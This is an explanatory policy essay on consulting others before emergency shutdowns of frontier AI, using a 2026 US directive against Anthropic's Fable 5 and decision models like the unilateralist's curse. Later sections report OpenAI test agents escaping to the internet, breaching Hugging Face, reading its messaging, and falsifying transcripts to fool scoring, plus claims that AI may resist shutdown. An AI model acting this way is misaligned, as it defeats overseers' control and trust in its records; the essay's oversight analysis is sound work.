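# Consulting others before emergency action on frontier AI

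## What is an emergency intervention on AI, and what does consulting first mean?

An emergency intervention on AI is a step taken at short notice to pause, restrict or disable the training or use of an AI system, by someone who thinks the system poses serious and imminent danger. Developers, regulators and states can all intervene, and each has to decide whether to act at once or first consult the companies and governments that the step will affect. This question arises mostly for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

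US officials faced that decision in June 2026. On June 9 the AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company added filters, which sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Within days officials believed they knew a way around the filters. It was unclear how much this mattered. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the demonstration the company had reviewed found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, which other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. At 5:21pm on June 12 the company received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign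 staff, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Evidence this doubtful is normal in the field. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes tests for dangerous capabilities as an immature science, in which rewording a prompt can change the result considerably. It also reports the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer biology exam questions without being able to help an amateur build a weapon.

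Anyone deciding whether to intervene can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is an intervention against a system that was not dangerous, and a missed danger is a failure to intervene in time against one that was. People still disagree about whether the June intervention was a false alarm. Anthropic restored access in stages, ending on July 1, after it had trained a new filter that blocked the bypass. This is equally consistent with a real flaw that needed fixing and a small one that never justified switching off the whole service.

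Most cases in the public record are missed dangers. Perez used two language models to code 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. But a database of harms will contain few false alarms, because unnecessary shutdowns rarely cause harm that gets logged.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "emergency" for outcomes on the scale of a natural disaster, with dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, caused either by someone using a model to build a weapon of mass destruction or by a model escaping its developer's control. But an intervention has to come before the harm, so it rests on a forecast. Under the definition used here, the party acting only has to believe in the danger, so the June directive counts even if that belief was mistaken.

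### Who acts on whom

A developer can act on its own model, a regulator can act on a service in its market, and a state can act on a project in another state. The case for consulting first depends on who bears the burden of the step, who can retaliate and whether anyone can undo it, so it is a mistake to discuss these interventions together, as people tend to do.

When a developer pauses its own model, most of the burden falls on the developer and its customers, so others have little reason to retaliate. The pause is also easy to reverse, since the model stays on the company's own servers. Signatories of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models already commit to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risks are not acceptable, and Perez notes that each signatory makes that judgement itself. Developers hold back mostly because of rivalry. Huamani and Chan (2026), in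 *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observed that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that they are competing to build ever more powerful models, so the industry's proposals depend on the companies moving together. A developer therefore has reason to consult mainly because its rivals may have the same fault in their own models or may use the pause to overtake it, and less because they need protecting from the pause.

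When a regulator blocks a service, the provider loses revenue, and every business that built on the service has to find a substitute immediately. Some regulators have wide powers to do this. According to Perez, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Providers can go to court, and their home governments can respond with trade measures. A regulator can lift a block, as the events of June showed, but the provider and its customers cannot recover the weeks they lost.

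The June directive is a variant of this case. The US government used export controls on a company in its own territory, and the effects reached users everywhere. According to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026), the order applied equally to Canada, France, Germany, the UK, Japan and Italy, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with the United States.

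A state that acts against another state's project is in a different position. It could impose sanctions, cut chip supplies, launch a cyberattack or, at the extreme, carry out a physical strike. The people harmed will have had no say in choosing the government that acted, the target may be able to retaliate with military force, and the bombing of a data centre can't be undone. These are reasons to consult first. But secrecy also matters most in this case, because a leaked warning could defeat the operation. Some draft treaties on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, try to set rules for such interventions.

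### From notification to consent

A party acts alone when it intervenes without the agreement of others affected. Consulting first requires a coordinating group, meaning the states, developers or authorities that have agreed to deal with AI emergencies together. If the United States had belonged to such a group with Britain, Japan and a few other allies in June, its obligations to them would have depended on the rule the group had adopted.

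- With no duty at all, the US government acts alone, as it did. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, described allies such as Britain as exposed to being cut off with no notice.
- Notification means telling others what one will do or has done, without asking for their view. London and Tokyo get a message when Anthropic gets the directive. The decision stays the same, but a British bank that relies on the model learns why it has gone dark and can start moving to another one.
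- Consultation means giving others the facts and a chance to respond before the decision is final, without giving them a veto. US officials share the demonstration on Friday afternoon and ask for answers by midnight, say. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, as Anthropic's statement mentions, so it might well have known whether the bypass was new. Washington could then go ahead anyway, or settle for ordering Anthropic to close that one hole.
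- Consent is a rule under which the action may not go ahead unless others agree. If Japan objects, Fable 5 stays on, for whoever holds the bypass as well as for everyone else.

In practice, a duty to consult can work much like a requirement for consent. If the rule sets no deadline for answers, a member that dislikes the plan can keep asking for more evidence, which amounts to a veto. Notification can also be mistaken for consultation. Key reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond to the directive, but the order had already gone out, so this was a deadline for compliance rather than a request for the company's view.

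Groups that adopt a duty to consult can soften it in three ways. An urgency exception lets a party act before consulting when delay would cause serious harm. A provisional measure is an emergency step that lapses after a fixed time unless it is confirmed. A later review examines whether the action was necessary and proportionate. Had all three applied in June, US officials could still have cut access on the Friday night, but the suspension would have expired after, say, a week unless the government confirmed it after the allies had heard the evidence. Someone outside the Commerce Department would also have reviewed the decision. Instead, access was restored through negotiation. Commerce kept the power to withdraw it again when it sees fit, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report.

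### Partners and targets

"Consult first" can mean consulting partners or consulting the target. Partners are the others who will be affected by the intervention or have to take part in it, such as allied governments, fellow regulators and rival developers. The target is whoever runs the system in question.

A partner and the target both complained after June, but a rule could satisfy either one without helping the other. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, spoke as a partner. He told Axios that trusted countries should be part of the process, "rather than having something that gets imposed." Anthropic, the target, accepted in a passage Perez quotes that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

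The target usually knows the most about the system, so it is the best source of corrections, but it is also the least neutral. Warning it also gives it time to hide evidence, move copies of the model or speed up its work. Partners know less but mostly have less reason to distort the truth, except for rival developers, who gain from a competitor's shutdown. When a developer pauses its own model, there is no separate target, so it can consult only partners.

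Perez points out that a sufficiently capable AI system may itself resist being switched off, and may also tamper with the evidence people would use to decide whether to switch it off. If such a system can read the company's email, consulting the company may warn the system. It is unclear how often this would matter. Only two of the 1,213 incidents in Perez's data involved a system resisting a stop. In one, a robotaxi drove away from a police officer, and in the other, a chatbot's operators at first failed to correct it.

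### Stopping training and stopping deployment

A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of data and practice tasks through thousands of chips, often for months, and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights. Deployment is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Between training and deployment, the developer tests the model and uses it internally, a stage that outsiders rarely see.

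Pausing a training run leaves chips idle and delays the developer, but the public doesn't notice. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so they can usually resume the run where it stopped. The danger is often weeks away because it comes from what the model will be able to do once training ends, which leaves time to consult others before pausing.

Withdrawing a deployed model hurts people immediately. Key says it can put security, business operations and public services at risk, and that withdrawing Fable 5 caused little disruption only because the model had been out for a few days. The deadline can also be much shorter, because if people are already misusing the model, the misuse continues during the discussion. Consulting is therefore most useful when the model is already deployed, but that is also when there is the least time for it.

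Sometimes a stop will not work without other people's help. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools on its own, may run across several companies' machines, and Perez warns that stopping it at one point may leave it running elsewhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that as AI spreads through infrastructure and institutions, intervention may require coordinated action and a clear view of what a shutdown can still prevent. In the extreme case, the developer has published a model's weights, so anyone may hold a copy and no single party can switch off all the copies.

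Training and testing do not always allow time for consultation. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test of hacking skills found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing that an AI developer was responsible, so it could not have consulted OpenAI first. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

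Laws have so far focused on deployment. The binding stop provisions that Perez found apply to systems in operation, services, and products on the market. Promises to hold back development appear only in voluntary documents: three companies' safety frameworks and the commitments developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

### Who could take the call

Several bodies could serve as a coordinating group, but none has that role yet. Governments have the authority to order a halt but no standing forum for AI emergencies, apart from the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September. That month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

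The government-backed AI safety institutes are the natural place to send technical evidence, and they already belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network works on making test methods and results comparable, which is well short of handling emergency consultations. Scholefield and colleagues propose going much further, with a treaty that would give a network of institutes the authority to pause development. The institutes would then intervene themselves, as well as being consulted by others.

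An industry body could probably move fastest, because its members run the models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies and coordinating capability checkpoints, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez objects that this addresses the pace of development but doesn't settle who may stop a system that is already running. A treaty council has only been proposed.

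As of November 2026, no published instrument appears to create a general duty to consult others before an emergency intervention on AI. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company frameworks. Seven contain binding stop requirements, and none gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop. The survey is probably not exhaustive, as Perez concedes, and governments may have private understandings that no survey would catch.

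Developers do have duties to report incidents. Zhang and colleagues list deadlines of two days under the EU code for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 24 hours in California for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 72 hours in New York for safety incidents. A developer can meet all of these duties without telling anyone that it is about to withdraw a model, let alone consulting anyone.

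The newest text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also does not commit its signatories to joint action in a crisis. They only recognize the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help." The nine governments and nine companies that signed promise early warning and information sharing, and the developers among them promise to keep the means to shut down models within their control, including during training. The declaration is non-binding, as Global News noted in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, and the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit covered it in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

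## What errors can consultation prevent?

Consultation can prevent a kind of mistake that careful, well-meaning people make. When several parties can each take a step on their own, the step happens as soon as one of them thinks it is a good idea. If it is a bad idea, the party that most overestimates its value decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

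"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one calculates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the temperature falls by almost 1°. None of the countries is selfish or careless. In a real case, the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but Austin was the one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

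Suppose that a step would be harmful, and that each of n parties judges it independently, with some random error. Let p be the chance that one party's error is large enough to make the step look beneficial. All n parties hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Bostrom and colleagues work this out for a step whose true value is −1, with estimation errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single party would wrongly take the step about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one party does is about 50% with four parties and 58% with five, and it would be 97% with twenty, as in the geoengineering story. The risk rises even though no party is biased towards acting, because the group acts on its highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

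Good steps don't have the same problem. If the true value were +1, the step would be missed only if all five parties were too pessimistic, which has about a one in 10,000 chance of happening.

### Wrongful launches and wrongful stops

With frontier AI, the step can be releasing a system. If five developers could each release a system with some dangerous ability, the most optimistic of them decides whether it is released.

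Fear of rivals can make this worse. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, but he told nobody until war broke out. He then confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and this set off the British bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to build AI with general human-level ability, has a similar result. The more a developer fears catastrophe, the lower its threshold for launching first, provided it believes its own system is safer than its rival's. As with the original curse, the wrong party makes the decision, though here the cause isn't random error. A planner acting for everyone would launch only when the expected gain to all outweighed the risk of ruin.

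The emergency action can also be a shutdown, in which case the most alarmed party decides. If five governments could each have taken Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide in June, and the bypass was in fact trivial, one government overestimating the danger would have been enough to take the model down. A government can reverse a shutdown, so the damage is smaller than with an irreversible launch, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse persists in a milder form. The parties waste resources undoing mistakes, and one may repeatedly switch a system off while another switches it back on.

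Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because any one party can then block the step and the most pessimistic judgement of its value decides. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse in reverse. Their main real example is the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interest, while others may reflect an honest but mistaken view of the common good. If an emergency stop needs everyone's consent, the decision falls to whoever is least worried about the system. The group will then have very few false alarms but will miss many real dangers.

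### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Someone acting for the common good who could carry out or spoil a plan alone should become less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this: deliberating together, adjusting one's own judgement, and deferring to the group.

Consultation on an AI emergency is a form of joint deliberation, in which the parties share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, hoping to resolve their disagreement. But this takes time, the parties may not know who else could act, and some evidence is dangerous to share, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. People also sometimes still disagree after seeing all the same facts.

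A party that can't talk to the others can still adjust its own judgement. A sensible bidder in an auction offers less than their estimate, because winning suggests they guessed too high. Similarly, a government about to stop an AI model can ask what it would mean if the other four governments had looked at the same system and left it alone. In one version of the paper's model, a party deciding alone should act whenever it estimates the benefit to be above zero. With two parties, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

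This correction is harder to make than it looks. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* describes a scientist deciding whether to publish a risky paper. Her choice matters only if nobody else publishes, which suggests that everyone else thinks publishing is a bad idea, so she stays silent. But if the others reason the same way, their silence isn't evidence against publishing, and she should trust her own judgement. The solution is for each scientist with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time.

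The essay's example has fifteen scientists whose impressions are each right 75% of the time. If they simply follow their impressions, a harmful paper gets published about 99% of the time. Solving the essay's model for perfectly rational scientists gives about 43%, which is a big improvement but still terrible. A majority vote reduces the rate to below 2%, so private caution is a poor substitute for asking others what they think.

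Under the remaining remedy, deference, each party keeps its own opinion but lets the group decide what to do, following the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought." The parties could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the group's bias, though it would be hard to get anyone to accept it. The paper's best example is from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to halt research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the risks together. The halt held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for restarting the research.

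National law alone can't do this for AI. If every developer defers to its own government, the most permissive government decides what gets launched, just as the most permissive developer did before. A vote among governments raises the question of who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for including everyone the step would affect, but also for excluding any country that plans to go ahead whatever the result.

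A duty to consult only requires the party that wants to act to deliberate with others first. That party can then decide whether to adjust its judgement or defer to them.

### Five parties and one alarm

An example with invented rates shows how the number of parties that must agree before a stop goes ahead matters. Suppose five parties independently assess a suspicious AI system. Each has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm if the system is safe and an 80% chance of spotting the danger if it is real.

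| Parties that must agree | Chance of stopping a safe system | Chance of stopping a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 99.97% |
| Two | 8% | 99.3% |
| Three | 0.9% | 94% |
| Four | 0.05% | 74% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% |

If any one of the five parties may stop the system, the group almost never misses a danger, but it stops four safe systems in ten. Requiring all five to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but the group then misses two dangers in three. A majority rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single party deciding alone, which stops 10% of safe systems and 80% of dangerous ones. Consultation can therefore keep a group from stopping a safe system, and it can also give the group the confidence to stop a dangerous one that a lone authority would have let run.

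The general version comes from *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), an economics paper on organisations whose members make mistakes when accepting or rejecting projects. If each of n members approves a project with probability p, and at least k must approve it, the chance of acceptance is the sum of C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j) from j = k to j = n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. The table uses this formula, with "stop the system" as the project.

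A polyarchy, in their terms, is an organisation that accepts a project as soon as any one member approves it. In a hierarchy, each level in turn has to approve the project. The earlier *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) describes the simplest case, with only two decision-makers. The polyarchy accepts more bad projects and the hierarchy rejects more good ones. With the rates above, two parties that can each stop a system alone would catch 96% of dangerous systems and wrongly stop 19% of safe ones. If both had to agree to stop a system, they would catch 64% and wrongly stop 1%.

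Sah and Stiglitz show that the best number of approvals to require depends on how common good projects are, how much a good project gains compared with what a bad one loses, and which kind of mistake the members tend to make. Majority rule is best in the special case where both kinds of individual error are equally likely and a project picked at random would break even.

That result gives a rough answer for AI. Suppose that one in twenty systems that come under suspicion is dangerous. With the five parties in the table, requiring three to agree is best if missing a danger is between about 1 and 27 times as harmful as a false alarm. If it is between about 27 and 970 times as harmful, two should have to agree. Letting any one party act is best only if a miss is more than about 970 times as harmful.

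Taking a chatbot offline for two weeks probably does hundreds of times less harm than the disasters people worry about, so it is worth getting a second opinion first, but not a third. Bombing another country's data centre by mistake could be nearly as bad as the disaster it was meant to prevent, so a rule for that should require more agreement. States that share an off-switch also have to choose how much agreement to require before it is used.

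The analysis so far ignores the time that consultation takes. Sah and Stiglitz add that delay is shortest when the members evaluate a project simultaneously and longest when they evaluate it one after another. A party that wants to consult four others should therefore contact them all at the same time.

### When the parties make the same mistake

The table assumes that the parties err independently, but in AI they often won't. Several governments may rely on the same unreliable test or the same document from a developer.

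Suppose a flaw in a test that all five parties use makes them all raise a false alarm on the same 5% of safe systems, while each party's overall false-alarm rate stays at 10%. The three-party rule then stops about 5% of safe systems instead of 0.9%. The rule that lets any one party act improves from 41% to about 28%, because more of the parties' mistakes fall on the same systems. If all five relied entirely on one test, every rule in the table would give 10% and 80%, and consultation would only add delay.

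An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) cites work showing that majority voting can tolerate some correlation between voters' judgments before it performs worse. But consultation can create correlation if members hear the leading country's view before forming their own. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023), which models how beliefs spread among scientists, concludes that a tendency to conform has complex and sometimes harmful effects on what communities believe. A coordinating group can reduce the problem by collecting each member's assessment before circulating anyone else's. It also helps if members test the system in different ways, because agreement between people who used the same test is weak evidence that they are right.

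### When the parties want different things

The basic model also assumes that everyone wants the same outcome, which isn't true of rival developers or of governments that want their own industry to win.

One biased member can defeat the most extreme voting rules. If one of the five always votes to stop, a rule that lets any one party act will shut down every safe system it is applied to. If one always votes against, a rule of unanimity will never stop anything. The three-party rule is much less affected. With a member who always votes to stop, it stops about 5% of safe systems and 97% of dangerous ones. With a member who always votes against, it stops 0.4% of safe systems and 82% of dangerous ones. Bias on this scale is a reason not to give any single party a veto, but a biased party can still be useful to consult, since a rival developer with a terrible motive may still be right that a bypass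 works.

### When one party knows more

In the table, every party has equally good evidence. But in a real emergency, an intelligence agency may have intercepted something nobody else has seen, or a developer may have logs of a model copying itself. If the parties simply vote, those who lack the crucial fact can outvote the one who has it.

This also limits how far a party should discount its own judgement. If four other governments have left a model running, that is evidence of its safety only if they have examined it. If they haven't looked, or have looked without the intercept, their inaction is very weak evidence. The party with the intercept should trust its own judgement more than the curse would suggest, but it should also check whether the others can explain what it has found.

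Showing the other parties the evidence is often better than holding a vote, because a vote reduces everything each party knows to yes or no. Sah and Stiglitz chose that restriction deliberately, reasoning that people can't share and process everything they know, but five parties in an emergency can usually share more than a yes or no.

In the earlier example of a harmful step with a true value of −1, someone takes the step 58% of the time when any of five parties may act on its own estimate. A majority vote reduces this to about 3%. If the parties share their estimates and all act on the average, it falls to about 1.3%, because the average reflects how strongly each party leans for or against the step. Nobody needs a veto for this to work. Each party can keep the right to act alone, and the number of parties with that right no longer matters because they all reach the same answer.

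Treating consultation as averaging is a simplification, because one fact can be more informative than five estimates. In June, anyone with access to other public models could have checked Anthropic's claim that those models found the same flaws. A vote among allied governments beforehand would have added little to the result.

The voting rule can still affect how much information people share. Saral, an economist who studied groups of five in laboratory experiments, notes that groups that can talk freely keep talking until everyone agrees, so the rule makes no difference to them. When talking is costly, they have reason to stop once they have the minimum number of votes. Officials in a hurry who need one ally's support may call only the ally most likely to give it. A duty to consult should therefore specify who must receive the evidence, separately from how many must agree.

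### Does acting alone deserve its bad name?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record that showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access presumably thought he should not leak them. The 2013 draft also discussed Galileo. The principle seems to imply that he should have obeyed the Church, an implication the draft called embarrassing.

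The draft offers several replies. People may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the ones who were wrong. The group that Ellsberg should have imagined voting could include the public, which might have wanted to know. And humanity may have been lucky, since centuries of reckless innovation could amount to one large bet on science that happened to succeed. I don't think a critic needs to accept the last reply, because it would protect the principle against almost any historical evidence.

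*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the threat of lawsuits or prison, and that a principle of conformity would add to it. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) similarly suggests that our instinct to go along with others may already offset the curse. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this is possible. If something else is already holding people back, removing the curse could make matters worse.

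This is the most serious objection for AI. Rivalry already discourages developers from pausing, and most recorded failures are missed dangers. If the usual failure is that nobody acts, a duty to ask permission would make that failure more common. But the effect of consultation depends on what it requires. Requiring consent makes every stop less likely, while sharing evidence can make a stop more or less likely. For example, an official with private doubts about a model may be more willing to act after learning that three other governments have the same doubts.

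Stanislav Petrov, one of the essay's heroes, also fits the case for consultation better than the case against it. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false and didn't pass it up the chain as a real attack. He was acting against the system around him, but he blocked a dangerous step, and he could do so only because the warning had to go through him. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, he was one level of a hierarchy, where each level can stop a bad proposal from going further.

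Some commenters on the essay thought that acting alone was mostly good in the past but becomes too risky once a technology can do irreversible harm. Another, whose advice was "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," warned that the members of a majority may all follow one guru, and so count for little more than one opinion.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but doubts that it matters very often, because institutions already catch many of the errors. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should send it on to the next stage even if other researchers wouldn't, because later stages are designed to find side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three.

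Armstrong was writing mainly about people who start risky projects, but the drug example also applies to stopping them. A single party should be free to raise an alarm on weak evidence if it only triggers an urgent check by others, but should need much stronger evidence if the alarm shuts off a service for millions of people without further review.

The 2013 draft also objects that helping a group to coordinate is good only if the group itself is good, which the published paper dropped as a separate point. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving, and note that the rest of society is better off if one does. A coordinating group made up only of leading AI developers could go wrong in the same way. Its members might honestly agree that a profitable model is safe enough, and a company that paused anyway would then benefit everyone. This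 is a reason to include people who don't profit from the model, and to leave each company free to pause its own.

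## When does waiting to consult cost more than it saves?

Comparing evidence with others improves a decision, but the danger continues while the parties talk. How long a party can reasonably wait depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm it could do, how much harm acting on a false alarm would do, and how soon it would be too late to act. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these factors combine.

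A government suspects that an AI system is dangerous. It can stop the system now, or consult its allies first and stop it only if they confirm the danger. Let

- p be the chance that the danger is real,
- D the harm if nobody stops the system in time,
- F the cost of a false alarm,
- h the hourly rate at which the harm becomes irreversible, and
- T the number of hours spent consulting.

If the government acts at once, it prevents the harm, but it incurs a loss of F whenever the system was safe. The average loss is (1 − p)F.

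If it consults first, and the consultation always finds the truth, it never raises a false alarm. But a real danger may become irreversible in the meantime. The chance of that happening within T hours is 1 − e^(−hT), so the average cost is pD(1 − e^(−hT)). Consulting is better as long as this is less than (1 − p)F, which gives a time limit of

T = −(1/h) ln(1 − (1 − p)F / pD)

With p = 0.3, D = 10 and F = 1, acting now costs 0.7. If h = 0.01, meaning that a real danger has about a 1% chance of becoming irreversible each hour, consulting is better for up to about 27 hours. If h = 0.1, the limit is only 2.7 hours. Changing the other numbers moves the limit a lot too:

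| Assumptions | Limit if h = 0.01 | Limit if h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3, D = 10 | 27 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Danger less likely (p = 0.1) | 230 hours | 23 hours |
| Danger more likely (p = 0.5) | 11 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Harm ten times greater (D = 100) | 2.4 hours | 14 minutes |

A party that is fairly sure of a danger has less to learn from others, so it should wait less. Because of the unilateralist's curse, a government that starts at p = 0.5 might lower its estimate to 0.1 after noticing that four others have examined the same system without alarm. It could then justify consulting for more than nine days in the slower case, instead of less than half a day. If the chance of danger is below one in eleven, stopping the system at once is worse on average than leaving it alone, so the government should look for more evidence however long that takes.

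### When the advice can be wrong

Real consultations make mistakes. Suppose this one catches 80% of false alarms but also wrongly stops 5% of justified actions. The cost of consulting becomes

0.2(1 − p)F + pD(1 − 0.95e^(−hT))

With the original numbers, the limits fall to about 16 hours and 1.6 hours. Even an instant consultation now leads to a loss of 0.29, about half of it from false alarms that the allies fail to catch and half from real dangers that they persuade the government not to stop.

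If D is 100 instead of 10, that 5% error makes a binding consultation worse than acting at once, even if the answer arrives immediately. A government that keeps the final say can avoid this by ignoring an objection. An objection from the allies lowers the chance of danger from 30% to about 2.6%, but a 2.6% chance of losing 100 is still worse than a near-certain loss of 1. The government should therefore stop the system whatever the allies say, so it has no reason to wait for their answer. With these error rates, this is true whenever D is more than about 37 times F. For the largest dangers, a quick consultation is worthwhile only if it is very reliable, and a consent rule is hard to justify.

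### Why a fixed waiting period fails

A mandatory 24-hour wait would work well in some of these cases and very badly in others. If the consultation is always right and h = 0.01, waiting 24 hours leads to a loss of 0.64, slightly less than acting at once. If h = 0.1, the loss is 2.7, nearly four times that of acting at once. With the fallible consultation, 24 hours is too long even in the slower case. A 90-minute rule would suit both speeds, but it would force people to hurry when they had days to spare.

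The party often won't know how fast the danger is moving. If h is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.1, the limit for a perfect consultation is about 5.4 hours, far below the 15-hour average of the limits for the two values, because most of the losses come early, in the fast case. A party that can't tell how much time it has should therefore plan for something closer to the fast case.

The model also assumes that the danger grows at a steady rate, but many dangers increase in steps. If a developer plans to publish an AI model's weights on Friday, a government may lose nothing by consulting from Monday to Thursday, but if it is still consulting on Saturday, it has missed its chance to prevent the release. In such cases, a cutoff date for consultation is more useful than a limit in hours.

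### Stopping first and consulting afterwards

So far we have assumed that the government incurs all of F the moment it acts. But much of the cost of switching off an AI service builds up over time, and the government can limit it by switching the service back on. The government can therefore also stop the system first and consult while it is off.

Suppose F is the loss from two weeks offline, spread evenly over that time. With p = 0.3, the stop is unnecessary 70% of the time, so each hour offline has an expected loss of about 0.002F. With h = 0.01, each hour of leaving the system on has an expected loss of about 0.03F, roughly 14 times as much as stopping first. Leaving the system on during the consultation has the lower expected loss only if a real danger would take more than about six weeks to have an even chance of becoming irreversible.

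This is a strong argument against waiting, but it depends on how much of the cost the government can undo. Customers may leave for good, and a business can't recover a lost day's trade. For a perfect 24-hour consultation at h = 0.01, stopping first is still better unless about 90% of F is lost at the moment of switching off. At h = 0.001, waiting is better if as little as 3% of F is lost at that moment. Being able to undo an action is therefore a good reason to skip consultation in a fast emergency, but a fairly weak one in a slow emergency.

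If the government has no obligation to restore a suspended service, a two-day precaution can last for months, and a false alarm then costs far more than F. Provisional measures are meant to prevent this, but they don't help with a physical attack on a data centre, where almost all of the cost of a mistake is immediate.

Security companies have reached a similar view about automated defences. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* recommends automated action where delay would do serious harm and errors are limited or reversible, with people deciding on anything that could seriously disrupt a business. Recorded Future sells such automation, but its reasoning holds regardless. OpenAI has adopted a version of this approach for its own research. Under a rule described in its technical report on the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expects staff called to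 a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Other reasons to act alone

Consulting can warn the target as well as delay action, and both are arguments for discretion. The usual answer to the risk of warning the target is to consult partners but not the target.

Consulting partners first doesn't work if the target is an AI system that can read their messages. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's internal messaging platform and might have been able to see any discussion there about stopping them. They also interfered with their own records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents did this to fool the test's scoring, but people deciding whether to stop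 them would have relied on the same transcripts. Consulting by phone, or on a network the system can't reach, reduces the risk. If the system might be watching everything, it is safer to switch it off before consulting.

Consultation also risks leaks. If twenty officials learn of a working way around a model's safeguards, one of them may pass it on and enable the misuse that the consultation was supposed to prevent. But consulting people often doesn't require telling them everything. An ally can say whether it has seen similar behaviour without receiving the method. When someone does need the details, the group can be very small. On July 6, OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw that OpenAI's agents had used to break into JFrog's software, because JFrog had to know about it to fix it. However, people who see less evidence give worse advice, so protecting a secret may turn a reliable consultation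 into one that wrongly stops 5% or more of justified actions.

A consulted party may also stall, for instance to protect its own country's leading company. In the model, this makes T longer. Stalling works only if the party that wants to act has to wait for a reply, so it gains nothing if that party announces when it will decide and keeps to that time. A dishonest answer is harder to deal with because checking it takes time. That is a good reason to first consult the people whose claims are easiest to verify.

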